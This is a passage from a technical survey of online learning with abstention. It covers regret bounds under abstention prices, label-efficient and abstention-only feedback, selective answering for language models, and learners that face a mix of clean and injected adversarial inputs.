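Their proof places the two labels at −1/2 and +1/2 and an abstention at 0. The loss is the distance from the true label raised to the power q = log₂(1/c), so a wrong label, at distance 1, has loss 1, and an abstention, at distance 1/2, has loss (1/2)^q = c. For c = 1/4 this is the squared error, and as c approaches 1/2 it approaches the plain distance. Audibert had already proved a lower bound for learning from random examples with such losses. The bound also applies to online learning, because picking one of a low-regret online learner's T successive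 prediction rules at random would give a good predictor for random examples.

The lower bound cannot extend to c = 0, because abstaining then adds no loss, and a learner that always abstains never has positive regret.

### Changing prices and infinite classes

The price of an abstention may vary, for instance if the people who handle the difficult cases are busier on some days. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's learner can handle this without knowing the price before it answers, because only the learning rate depends on c. Let c_t be the price on round t, never above 1/2, and let n be the number of rounds on which 1 − 2c_t is smaller than η. For η up to 1, the regret is at most

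(ln N)/η + ηn/8.

A few rounds on which abstaining has no advantage add little to the bound. Suppose the price is 0.4 except on 1,000 rounds, when it is 1/2. With 1,000 experts and a learning rate of η = 0.2, the bound is 34.5 + 25 = 59.5. If the price is 1/2 on 10,000 rounds instead, the same learning rate gives 284.5, but lowering η to about 0.074 reduces the bound to 186.

Much of the benefit of abstaining can remain even when prices are often close to 1/2. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, the best learning rate gives a bound of about 343 over a million rounds, and the bound grows with T^(1/3) instead of √T. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also give a version that doesn't require the prices in advance. It lowers its learning rate whenever the rate is too high for the current price. Its guarantee is within about a factor of two of the guarantee for the best fixed rate, apart from a small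 extra term.

The method extends to more than two labels with the same bound. If no label has more than half the weight, the learner always abstains.

It also extends to an infinite hypothesis class with finite Littlestone dimension L. Ben-David and colleagues had shown how to replace such a class with at most (eT/L)^L experts over T rounds. Using these experts with η = 1 − 2c gives a regret of at most L ln(eT/L)/(1 − 2c). For L = 10, c = 0.4 and a million rounds, this bound is about 626, compared with 7,910 for the same method without abstentions. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) records that the best possible regret without abstentions is of order √(LT), so the improvement is not due to comparing with a weak method.

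Being able to abstain at a fixed price does not help if L is infinite. For thresholds on [0,1], the adversary can play midpoints as before, but choose each label by a coin toss. Each prediction is then wrong with probability 1/2, and each abstention adds c to the loss. Some threshold still fits all the labels, so the expected regret is at least cT.

### From average results to single runs

Neu and Zhivotovskiy bound the learner's regret only on average over its random choices, so a single run could have much higher regret. They left open whether a similar bound holds with high probability.

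The answer built on *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* (van der Hoeven, 2020), which combined the same abstention rule with AdaHedge, an algorithm that sets its own learning rate. The learner does not need to know c, and its expected regret is at most (ln N)/(1 − 2c) + (4/3) ln N + 2. For 1,000 experts and c = 0.4, this bound is about 45.7.

*A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022) proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this learner's regret is at most on the order of (ln N + ln(1/δ))/(1 − 2c). Lowering δ (the failure probability) from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore increases the bound by an amount that does not depend on T.

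Their proof uses a second version of the bound on expected regret, in which A is the expected number of abstentions:

2(ln N)/(1 − 2c) + (4/3) ln N + 2 − A(1 − 2c)/4.

The learner's only random choice is whether to abstain. When the experts largely agree, it rarely abstains and its loss hardly varies. When they disagree, its loss varies more, but abstaining also reduces that loss by more. The last term in the formula is large enough to cover the extra variation.

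Because of the same term, a learner that abstains very often must do better than the best expert. For 1,000 experts and c = 0.4, the bound becomes negative once the expected number of abstentions exceeds about 1,606. At c = 0.49, where each abstention saves very little, the threshold is about 140,400.

Later work has applied regret to other forms of abstention. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats abstention as a bandit problem, in which the learner picks one of several options each round and sees only the loss of the option it picked.

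### One total, many possible mixes

A low regret does not guarantee few mistakes or few abstentions. Suppose the best of 1,000 experts makes 100,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and c = 0.4. Rearranging the last bound gives

expected mistakes + 0.45 · expected abstentions ≤ 100,080.

This allows 100,080 mistakes and no abstentions, or about 222,400 abstentions and no mistakes. A hospital whose specialists can review only 50,000 cases could not handle that many abstentions. Raising c would discourage abstentions, but no value of c below 1/2 sets a firm limit on them. If even the best expert errs in more than a fraction c of the rounds, a learner that always abstains has negative regret.

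In some problems, a learner can keep regret low while staying within a separate limit on abstentions. In *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints*, Bhaskara, Kumar and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that chooses a point in a ball of radius 1 instead of a label. The loss is the inner product of that point and a vector revealed afterward. If the vectors have length 1, each abstention gives the learner a fixed gain of α, but the total number of abstentions must stay small.

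With α = 0.5, their algorithm has an expected regret of at most about 1,206 over a million rounds and abstains at most 40,000 times on average. The regret bound grows with log T and the limit on abstentions with √T. They also proved that a learner that asks for hints about the next vector instead of abstaining needs on the order of √T hints to keep its regret below order √T. For predicting labels, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) likewise bounds mistakes and abstentions separately instead of combining them through a price.

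## When the right answer is shown only after an abstention (1997 to 2025)

When a hospital's program abstains on a scan and a specialist reads it instead, the hospital soon learns what the scan shows. But if the program labels the scan and nobody checks, the hospital may never find out whether the label was right. Most of the learners described so far receive the true label on every round, so they can change strategy after each mistake. A learner that receives the true label only after abstaining can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

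### Three kinds of feedback

What a learner sees at the end of a round depends on the application:

- **Full feedback:** the learner sees the true label on every round. A program that forecasts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, even if it declined to make a forecast.
- **Censored feedback:** the learner sees the true label only after a prediction. A chatbot's user can mark an answer as right or wrong, but has nothing to mark if the chatbot says "I don't know".
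- **Abstention-only feedback:** the learner sees the true label only after an abstention. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, give the example of a smart speaker that sends difficult requests to a large model on a server. It receives the server's answer to those, but nobody checks the requests that it handles itself.

The class of singletons shows how much this matters. A learner with full feedback can predict − every time until its single mistake reveals which string is labelled +. If labels are shown only after abstentions, the same learner never sees that label because it never abstains. An adversary can then force 1,000 mistakes by showing that string 1,000 times.

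Censored feedback has the opposite problem. At k = 0, the learner no longer finds out the right label by abstaining, so it has to abstain every time the same input comes back.

### Paying for labels

In *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, Helmbold and Panizza (1997) studied a learner that always predicts and then chooses whether to request the true label. They had in mind tasks such as sorting web documents, which a program can collect automatically but a person has to read to label. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake only if the learner did not request the label, because a learner that asks can wait for the answer before acting. A request is therefore equivalent to an abstention with abstention-only feedback.

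The learner hears from N experts, at least one of whom is always right. Its version space contains the experts that fit every label it has requested. If the stream has no fixed length, the adversary can have one expert in the version space predict + while the rest predict −, and repeat this until the learner requests a label. If the learner is certain to request one eventually, the adversary reveals −, which eliminates only one expert. If there is a chance that the learner never does, the adversary makes + the true label, and the expected number of mistakes grows without limit. The adversary can therefore force N − 1 requests from any learner that keeps its expected mistakes bounded.

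With fewer requests, the number of mistakes has to depend on the length of the stream. Let Q be the expected number of requests in T rounds. Helmbold and Panizza prove that if Q is at most N/3, an adversary can force at least

2T/(9Q)

expected mistakes on any learner that predicts with the majority of the version space.

The adversary uses 3Q of the experts and divides the stream into 3Q equal blocks. In each block, a different one of these experts predicts + and everyone else predicts −. The adversary picks one of these 3Q experts at random to be always right. The learner makes only Q requests on average, so the chance that it asks during that expert's block is at most 1/3. If it doesn't ask, it is wrong on all T/(3Q) rounds of the block.

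A simple learner comes within a factor of about 4.5 log₂ N of this limit. Whenever the surviving experts disagree, it requests the label with probability Q/T. As with majority vote, it can make at most log₂ N requests on rounds where the majority is wrong. On average, it makes T/Q − 1 mistakes before each such request, so it makes at most (T − Q)(log₂ N)/Q mistakes in expectation.

For 1,000 experts, a million rounds and 100 requests, the lower bound is about 2,220 mistakes and the simple learner's upper bound is about 99,600. The learner can do better by asking more often when the vote is close, because a request is less likely to be worthwhile when only one expert disagrees. It would ask about once in 2,560 rounds when the experts split evenly, and about once in 25,500 when only one disagrees. This lowers the upper bound to about 25,500 mistakes with the same expected number of requests.

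### A strict limit on requests

Helmbold and Panizza also solved the version in which Q is a strict limit. They found no simple formula for the lowest expected number of mistakes, but they showed that it equals (T − Q) times a number that depends only on N and Q. A program can compute these numbers in advance and use them to choose the best probability of asking on each round.

With three experts and one request, for example, a learner that asks on the first round may find that the majority was right. Two experts then remain, and the learner has to toss a coin whenever they disagree, which leads to about 500 expected mistakes over 1,000 rounds. When t rounds are left and the vote is two to one, the optimal learner instead asks with probability 2/(t + 1). Its expected number of mistakes is at most 333.

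The learner has to randomize its requests, because if it followed a fixed rule, the adversary could make the majority right whenever the learner asked and wrong whenever it did not. Randomizing its predictions helps only when the experts split evenly or the requests have run out. In the price model with full feedback, by contrast, the learner has to randomize its answers to keep regret low.

### Competing with a rule that never errs

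These results assume that one expert is always right, but there is no guarantee of this for a smart speaker's small model. Some requests may be too hard for every rule the speaker can run, so it must keep sending them to the server. Gangrade and colleagues let each of N rules either predict a label or abstain on each input. They compare the learner with the rule that abstains least among those that make no mistakes on the whole stream. Such a rule always exists because they include one that always abstains.

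They count the learner's mistakes and its excess abstentions separately. If the best error-free rule abstains 200,000 times and the learner abstains 201,000 times, the learner has 1,000 excess abstentions. This excess is a kind of regret, but they don't assign it a weight and add it to the mistakes.

Their main algorithm keeps a version space of rules that it has not yet seen make a mistake. It also has an exploration rate q, which is the probability of abstaining just to see a label. On each input, it does the following:

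1. If all surviving rules give the same answer, give that answer, even if it is "I don't know".
2. Otherwise, abstain with probability q. Use the true label to remove every rule that predicted a wrong one.
3. If it did not abstain in step 2, give any label that a surviving rule predicts.

The best error-free rule always survives. If all surviving rules abstain, that rule abstains too, so the learner's abstention doesn't add to the excess. Only the random abstentions in step 2 can add to it, and they number at most qT on average.

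Whenever a rule is wrong, it disagrees with the error-free rule, so the learner reaches step 2 and catches the error with probability q. A rule can therefore be wrong at most 1/q times on average before the learner removes it. Each of the learner's mistakes comes from following a wrong rule, so N rules lead to at most N/q expected mistakes.

For a fixed number of rules, setting q = T^(−μ) with μ between 0 and 1 gives on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) excess abstentions. The table shows these values for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on N.

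| μ | Exploration rate q | Mistakes | Excess abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 31,623 |
| 1/2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3/4 | 1 in 31,623 | 31,623 | 32 |

If a mistake does as much harm as 1,000 abstentions, the first row is by far the best of the three.

The omitted factors can be large. With ten rules and q = 1/1,000, the learner makes fewer than 10,000 mistakes on average. Gangrade and colleagues also prove a bound for an adaptive adversary, which chooses each input and label after seeing the learner's earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then makes at most 9N ln(2N/δ)/q mistakes, or about 684,000 in this example for δ = 0.01.

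### Why the product cannot be much smaller than T

In every row of the table, the mistakes and excess abstentions multiply to a million, the number of rounds T. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make this product grow more slowly than T, even if the inputs and labels are independent random draws.

Their proof uses a single input, repeated every round, and two rules, one that predicts + and one that abstains. In the first of two possible situations, the label is always +, so the best error-free rule never abstains and every abstention by the learner is an excess one. In the second, each label is − with a small probability γ, so the rule that predicts + is sometimes wrong and the learner should always abstain.

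The learner can tell these situations apart only if it happens to see a − after abstaining. Suppose it abstains K times on average in the first situation. In the second, the chance that it sees nothing but + and behaves in the same way is at least (1 − γ)^K, and a fraction γ of its predictions are then wrong. Its expected number of mistakes is therefore at least

γ((1 − γ)^K · T − K).

With a million rounds, K = 1,000 and γ = 1/1,000, this comes to about 367 mistakes. With full or censored feedback, the learner could predict + until its first mistake and abstain from then on. It would make one mistake in the second situation and have no excess abstentions in either situation.

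### The cost of having many rules

The upper and lower bounds match in T but not in N. The main algorithm's bound on mistakes is proportional to the number of rules, and an adversary can force mistakes with each rule in turn. Suppose rule i, for i = 0, 1, 2, ..., abstains on inputs up to i and predicts + on larger ones. The adversary shows input 1 repeatedly with the label −, and only rule 0 predicts there. The learner follows rule 0 until a random abstention reveals the correct label, after about 1/q rounds. The adversary then moves to input 2, where rule 1 is the only remaining rule that predicts, and continues in the same way.

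Nobody knows whether a different algorithm could avoid this cost while keeping the same dependence on T. Gangrade and colleagues give three partial answers:

- If there are few different inputs, their number can replace N in the bound. Once the learner has seen a label for an input, every surviving rule either predicts that label there or abstains. If the learner later sees a different label for the same input, only abstaining remains.
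- A second algorithm, for independent random draws, needs only a logarithmic factor in N. It picks a surviving rule before looking at the input, favouring rules that have abstained less often. However, its guarantee is very loose. With 600 rules, a million rounds and q = 1/1,000, it allows about 7,400 excess abstentions, but the bound on mistakes is over two million, more than the number of rounds.
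- A third algorithm combines mistakes and abstentions into one weighted loss. It needs only a logarithmic factor in N against an adaptive adversary, but equal limits on mistakes and excess abstentions then grow as T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2). For a million rounds, that is 10,000 of each instead of 1,000, again without constants.

### Tests on images and gas sensors

Gangrade and colleagues tested the second algorithm on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, abstaining revealed the true class. The other dataset contains readings from 16 chemical sensors exposed to six gases. The learner had readings from only eight sensors, and abstaining revealed the output of a model that used all 16. For each dataset, they trained 600 rules with different balances between accuracy and abstention.

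All of these rules made mistakes, so the researchers relaxed the condition for removing one. In the longer tests, a rule could be wrong on 1% of the labels seen, plus an allowance for chance. After 100 labels, for example, the learner would drop a rule with three mistakes. The researchers compared the learner with the rule that made the fewest mistakes.

In runs of up to 4,000 rounds, averaged over 100 repetitions, the learner had few or no excess abstentions, and often abstained less than that rule. But it also made more mistakes, which makes it easier to abstain less. The researchers therefore also compared it with the rule that abstained least while making no more mistakes than the learner. Its excess abstentions over this rule appeared to grow roughly as √T.

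They also ran 200 combinations of error tolerance and exploration rate (1.5% to 28.5%) for 500 rounds each. The learner's mixes of mistakes and abstentions came close to the best that any single rule could achieve in hindsight. At the worst settings, it made about 50 mistakes on the photographs and 120 on the gas readings, or 10% and 24% of the rounds. The classifiers would make about as many mistakes without abstaining, since the paper lists their accuracy as about 90% and 77% (though its appendix lists 67% for the gas data).

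These tests used shuffled data, so they do not show how well the algorithm performs against an adversary. The relaxed removal rule also has no proven guarantee. The best exploration rate and tolerance varied with the data, and the researchers left open how a learner could choose them while learning.

### Learning only from the answers given

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *A Regret Perspective on Online Selective Generation* (later renamed *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*), designed a learner that decides which of a language model's answers to show. Each answer has a confidence score, such as how well it agrees with the model's other answers to the same question. On every round the learner picks a threshold, shows the answer if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise says "I don't know". Its feedback is censored, because it finds out whether an answer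 was right only if it showed that answer.

The aim is to keep the error rate among shown answers at or below a target while withholding as few answers as possible. A standard bandit algorithm would update only the threshold it picked, but Lee and colleagues can often use one result to update many thresholds. If the learner shows an answer with a score of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have shown it too, so the feedback applies to all of them. If the learner withholds it, every threshold above 0.8 would also have withheld it, and the loss for withholding is already known.

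With N candidate thresholds, sharing results in this way gives regret of order √(T ln N), the same as with full feedback. The standard algorithm's bound is larger by a factor of about √N, or about 32 for 1,000 thresholds.

Lee and colleagues convert this into a guarantee on the error rate that holds even if an adversary reacts to the learner's earlier decisions. With high probability, the rate exceeds the target by at most on the order of √((ln N)/T), divided by the share of questions answered. For N = 1,000 thresholds and T = 30,000 questions, two-thirds of them answered, the full formula gives a maximum excess of about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a target of 10% guarantees an error rate of at most about 21%.

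The measured error rates were much closer to the target. The table shows results for 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, with a target error rate of 20%. GPT-5.4 is from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 8B is a smaller model from Meta. Another language model judged whether the answers were right.

| Learner | Error rate, GPT-5.4 | Error rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
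| Shows every answer | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Standard bandit algorithm | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| Shares results between thresholds | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% |

In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions, the new learner had an error rate of about 11%, slightly above its 10% target. Without abstentions, the rate was 19%. The learner met a 20% target when another language model, which could see the learner's past decisions, chose questions to make it fail.

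A low error rate can require many abstentions. In a test on 3,528 factual claims taken from longer answers, about 48% were wrong. The learner reduced the error rate to 25% among the claims it let through, below its target of 30%, but it withheld 68% of all claims.

An overall target can also hide large differences between kinds of question. In streams that mixed Natural Questions with an easier trivia dataset, the learner's error rate was 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on the trivia questions. With GPT-5.4 and a target of 10%, the overall error rate was 7% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder dataset and 13.8% when four-fifths did.

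The learner also depends on the confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the maximum score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with equal scores, so a target error rate below 14.8% pushes the learner toward withholding everything. It still shows a few answers, and their error rate can be well above the target. The guarantee allows this because the permitted excess grows as the share of questions answered shrinks.

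## Streams that mix ordinary and adversarial inputs, with a known clean distribution (2023 to 2026)

A guarantee that must hold on every possible stream can be useless even for a simple class. With thresholds on [0,1], an adversary can force a mistake or an abstention on every round by always playing the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold, whereas independent random inputs rarely leave the learner uncertain. Many real streams lie between these cases. For example, most patients at a clinic have familiar combinations of symptoms, but a few have symptoms unlike anything in the clinic's records.

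*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model for streams that mix ordinary and adversarial inputs. The learner may abstain on adversarial inputs without penalty, as long as it rarely abstains on ordinary ones.

### The injection model

Before the stream starts, the adversary picks a target in H and a probability distribution for the ordinary inputs, called the clean distribution. Each round then has four steps:

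1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input. It has to decide before it sees that round's clean draw.
2. If it injects, it can pick any input. Otherwise the input is a new independent draw from the clean distribution.
3. The learner predicts a label or abstains.
4. The learner sees the true label, which comes from the target even if the input was injected.

The adversary can inject as many inputs as it likes, and the learner never finds out which ones. Every mistake counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on clean inputs.

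Goel and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees symptoms outside their area of knowledge. Declining to diagnose is right in that case, so the model does not penalize it. The model does penalize abstaining on ordinary patients, because a doctor who declined to diagnose them would be of no use. Blanchard and colleagues add an example from computer hardware. A processor can predict which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait until it has evaluated the condition. A wrong prediction wastes work, and waiting gives up the speed gain. Prediction is meant to speed up ordinary programs, but on malicious ones it is enough to be no slower than a processor that always waits. The processor evaluates the condition in either case, so it always receives the true label.

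Injected inputs can do harm even though their labels are correct. The learner can make a mistake on them when they arrive, and they stay in its history, where they can distort its estimate of what ordinary inputs look like.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* points out that the learner can count its mistakes but not its abstentions on clean inputs. Any limit on those abstentions therefore has to come from a proof. The problem would be easier if the learner found out after each abstention whether the input was clean, because it could then abstain until it had collected enough clean inputs to estimate their distribution.

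### Abstaining on every disagreement

The simplest learner for this model is enumeration, which predicts only when every hypothesis in the version space gives the same label. It never makes a mistake, so only its abstentions on clean inputs count as errors.

A learner of thresholds abstains on very few clean inputs. It abstains on a clean input only if that input falls in the gap between the largest known positive example and the smallest known negative one. The adversary can inject midpoints of this gap forever, but the learner abstains on those without penalty. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap, so they make abstentions on clean inputs rarer.

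The adversary controls when clean draws appear but not their values, so every order of the values is still equally likely. As on a purely random stream, the n-th clean draw lands in the gap with probability at most 2/n, so the expected number of abstentions on clean draws is at most about 2 ln T, or 28 in a million rounds. The infinite Littlestone dimension does not affect this bound, because it measures how many mistakes an adversary can force when the learner must always predict, and here the learner can abstain on adversarial inputs without penalty.

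Hanneke's *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) used the same kind of argument for general classes. It analyzed an active learning algorithm, which chooses the inputs whose labels it receives. The algorithm requests a label only when it cannot deduce that label from earlier ones, so its requests match enumeration's abstentions.

A clean draw is critical if the labels of the other clean draws do not determine its own label. Each of the n clean draws is equally likely to be the latest, so the chance that the latest one causes an abstention is at most the number of critical draws divided by n. For thresholds, at most two draws are critical.

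For each critical draw, some hypothesis disagrees with the target on that draw and agrees with it on all the others. The largest number of inputs that allows such a pattern is the star number, defined by Hanneke and Yang (2014) in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. It is the largest s for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_s and hypotheses h₀, …, h_s such that each hᵢ with i ≥ 1 disagrees with h₀ on xᵢ and agrees with it on the other s − 1 inputs. If the star number is s, enumeration makes at most about s ln T clean abstentions.

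The star number is 2 for thresholds but infinite for intervals. Suppose the target is a tiny interval that clean draws never hit, so every clean label is −. For any input outside the target, another tiny interval could contain that input and none of the others. Enumeration can't rule out that interval before seeing the label, so it abstains on every new clean input, which could mean a million clean abstentions in a million rounds.

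Goel and colleagues note that no other learner that never errs can do better, and that this learner's clean abstentions can grow more slowly than T only if the star number is finite. The star number is at least the VC dimension, but it can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small. Hanneke and Yang list linear separators and axis-aligned rectangles in two or more dimensions as further examples of classes where this happens.

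Requiring a minimum width makes the star number of intervals finite. Hanneke and Yang show that for intervals on [0,1] that are at least w wide, the star number lies between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. With w = 0.1 it is at most 22, so the learner abstains on at most about 300 clean inputs in a million rounds.

### A few mistakes make intervals learnable

Very narrow intervals cause trouble for the same reason as singletons and have the same remedy. The learner should guess − for a point that lies among known −'s and accept an occasional mistake.

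Let H be the class of unions of up to m intervals on [0,1], which has VC dimension d = 2m. Goel and colleagues' learner compares the labels of the nearest known inputs on either side of the new one. If the labels match, it predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. At the two ends, it can treat every point outside [0,1] as labeled −.

The mistake bound comes from counting how often the known labels change between − and +, read from left to right. Each mistake reveals a + between two −'s, or a − between two +'s, which adds two changes. A union of m intervals has at most 2m changes, so the learner makes at most m mistakes.

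The learner can abstain on a clean draw only if that draw is closer to some interval endpoint than every earlier clean draw on the same side. The m intervals have 2m endpoints with two sides each, so the learner abstains on the n-th clean draw with probability at most 4m/n. Over T rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most about 4m ln T. With two intervals and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 2 mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most about 110 clean draws.

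Goel and colleagues state a limit of m mistakes. They prove only 2m, but counting the label changes confirms that m is correct. Their limit of 2m ln T abstentions on clean inputs is too low by a factor of two, because they treat each interval as a single threshold when it has two endpoints.

### Why a list of approximate hypotheses fails

The rule for intervals depends on their left-to-right order, and most classes have no such order. To get a method that covers every class with finite VC dimension, Goel and colleagues assumed that the learner knows the clean distribution but not the target.

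A learner that knows the clean distribution could try to replace H with a finite list. If H has VC dimension d, a list of T^O(d) hypotheses is enough to include, for each hypothesis in H, one that is unlikely to differ from it on any of T clean draws. Majority vote on the list would then make on the order of d ln T mistakes and never abstain.

The approximation is good only on clean inputs, though, and the adversary can inject inputs where it fails. Suppose the list contains the thresholds 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on, and the true threshold is 0.5004. The adversary first injects 0.5002. Its label is +, which rules out every listed threshold up to 0.5. The adversary then injects 0.5006. Its label is −, which rules out 0.501 and everything above it, so no listed hypothesis is left. A finer list has the same weakness, because the adversary can always inject inputs between neighbouring thresholds.

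### Shattering probabilities

Goel and colleagues kept the full class and used the distribution to measure how much uncertainty remains. For a version space V, let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k new clean draws. So ρ₁ is the probability that hypotheses in V disagree about a clean draw, and ρ_k is 0 when k > d.

Intervals show why it helps to look beyond ρ₁. Suppose the class is single intervals, clean draws are spread evenly over [0,1], and every label so far is −. A tiny interval around any new input would still fit these labels, so ρ₁ stays at 1 however many inputs the learner has seen. But ρ₂ falls, because to shatter two new draws, V must contain an interval that covers both of them without covering a known −, so both must land in the same gap between known inputs. After 998 clean draws, the average probability of this is 2/1,000.

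Suppose a new input arrives in one of the gaps. If its label is +, the target interval must lie inside that gap, and ρ₂ drops almost to zero. If its label is −, ρ₂ hardly changes. The learner should predict −, because a mistake would remove nearly all of the uncertainty that ρ₂ measures. Enumeration uses only ρ₁, which is 1, so it abstains.

### The level-by-level algorithm of 2023

The 2023 algorithm works with one shattering probability at a time. It starts at level k = d and does the following on each input:

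1. Compute ρ_k for the two version spaces that would remain if the label were + or −.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρ_k, abstain. Otherwise predict the label with the larger value.
3. See the true label and remove the hypotheses that were wrong.
4. If ρ_k is now at most T^(−k), lower k by 1.

When k reaches 0, the learner switches to enumeration for the rest of the stream.

For thresholds, d is 1. The learner knows the clean distribution, so it can compute ρ₁, the probability that a clean draw lands in the gap. An input in the gap splits it in two, and the learner predicts the label that would leave the more probable part, so each mistake at least halves ρ₁. With T = 1,000,000, at most 20 mistakes bring ρ₁ down to one in a million. From then on, clean draws land in the gap too rarely to justify more mistakes, so the learner abstains on everything in it. The adversary can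 keep injecting midpoints, but they cause no further mistakes. This learner makes up to 20 mistakes and about one clean abstention, whereas enumeration makes no mistakes on thresholds but up to 28 clean abstentions.

For general classes, each mistake at level k reduces ρ_k to less than 60% of its value. Since ρ_k starts at 1 or less and the level ends when ρ_k falls to T^(−k), the learner makes at most about 2k ln T mistakes at that level. Goel and colleagues give the total as d² ln T, but summing their bounds for each level gives slightly more, about (d² + d) ln T.

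To bound the clean abstentions, take any input x and let V₊ and V₋ be the version spaces that would remain after each label. If both of them shatter the same k draws, then V shatters those draws together with x, because x can take either label alongside any labelling of the draws. If only one of them shatters the draws, V at least shatters the draws themselves. Averaging over the draws gives

ρ_k(V₊) + ρ_k(V₋) ≤ ρ_k(V) + σ_k(x),

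where σ_k(x) is the probability that V shatters x together with k new clean draws.

When the learner abstains, the left side is at least 1.2 ρ_k(V), so σ_k(x) must be at least 0.2 ρ_k(V). If x is a clean draw, the average value of σ_k(x) is ρ_{k+1}(V), the probability of shattering k + 1 clean draws. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average, so the learner abstains on a clean draw with probability at most 5ρ_{k+1}(V)/ρ_k(V).

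At level k, ρ_{k+1} has fallen to T^(−(k+1)) and ρ_k is above T^(−k), so this probability is at most 5/T. The learner therefore makes at most 5 clean abstentions per level on average. It makes at most one more after finishing all the levels, so the total is below 6d. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the stated bounds are about 1,382 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions.

Goel and colleagues note that the guarantees still hold if the learner never sees the label after an abstention. They also note that with lower values for ending each level, the learner can, with probability 1 − δ, avoid abstaining on any clean input, but the mistake bound rises to about d² ln(12Td/δ). With δ = 0.01, that is about 2,320 mistakes in the same example.

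They conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow with d rather than d², and suggested choosing the level anew on each round as a possible way to achieve this.

### One potential for all levels

Blanchard and colleagues proved the conjecture, but they did it by using all the levels at once. Their weighted shattering potential is

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

where ρ₀(V) is 1 as long as V contains any hypothesis, and β is a positive number that the learner chooses in advance.

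On each input, the learner computes Θ for V₊ and V₋. If both values are more than three-quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. It updates V only after a mistake, by removing the hypotheses that were wrong. If all hypotheses in V give the input the same label, one of the two values is 0, so the learner predicts that label.

**Mistakes.** The learner predicts the label with the larger potential, so a mistake leaves it with the smaller one, which is at most three-quarters of Θ(V). The potential starts at no more than 1 + β + … + β^d, which is at most (1 + β)^d. It never falls below 1, because the target always stays in V. After M mistakes, therefore,

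1 ≤ (3/4)^M · (1 + β)^d.

Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

**Clean abstentions.** If the learner abstains on x, the potentials of V₊ and V₋ add up to more than 1.5 Θ(V). Multiplying the 2023 inequality by β^k and adding up all the levels shows that they add up to at most

Θ(V) + σ₀(x) + βσ₁(x) + … + β^(d−1) σ_{d−1}(x).

(Here σ₀(x) is 1 if hypotheses in V disagree about x and 0 otherwise. The sum stops at d − 1 because V cannot shatter d + 1 inputs.) The σ terms must therefore add up to more than Θ(V)/2.

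For a clean draw, the average of σ_k(x) is ρ_{k+1}(V), so the average of the whole sum is

ρ₁(V) + βρ₂(V) + … + β^(d−1) ρ_d(V).

These are the terms of Θ(V) after the first, each divided by β, so the sum is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds Θ(V)/2 with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the learner abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs on average.

This second half depends on the weights. Adding a clean draw to a group of k draws turns a term at level k into a term at level k + 1, and the extra factor of β compensates for the change.

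Combining the levels also explains why there are fewer mistakes. In the 2023 algorithm, ρ_k can restart near 1 at each new level and then shrink by a factor of T^k. Over all the levels, these factors multiply to T^(d(d+1)/2), and each mistake accounts for only a constant factor. With β = T, the combined potential can shrink by a factor of only about T^d before it reaches 1.

The mistake bound holds on every run, even against an adversary that reacts to everything the learner has done, but the bound on abstentions on clean inputs holds only on average.

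### Choosing between mistakes and clean abstentions

The learner sets the balance through β. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the guarantees are as follows.

| β | Most mistakes | Clean abstentions, at most on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 320 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 160 | 20,000 |

The first row improves on both 2023 bounds, which are 1,382 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions. Each step down the table removes 80 mistakes and multiplies the clean abstentions by ten. The first step therefore adds less than a quarter of a clean abstention for each mistake it removes, and the last adds 225.

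If a mistake does as much harm as ten clean abstentions, β ≈ 5,750 gives the lowest combined guarantee, which allows about 300 mistakes and 350 clean abstentions. A learner that should almost never abstain on a clean input can set β above T. With β = 200 million, the average number of clean abstentions is at most 0.01, so there is at least a 99% chance of none. The limit on mistakes rises to 664, compared with about 2,320 for the 2023 algorithm at the same confidence.

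These limits can be well above the number of mistakes the learner makes on an easy class. For thresholds with β = 1,000,000, the formula gives a limit of 48 mistakes. But the learner makes at most 22, because each mistake at least halves the probability of the gap, and the learner cannot err once that probability is below 1/(3β).

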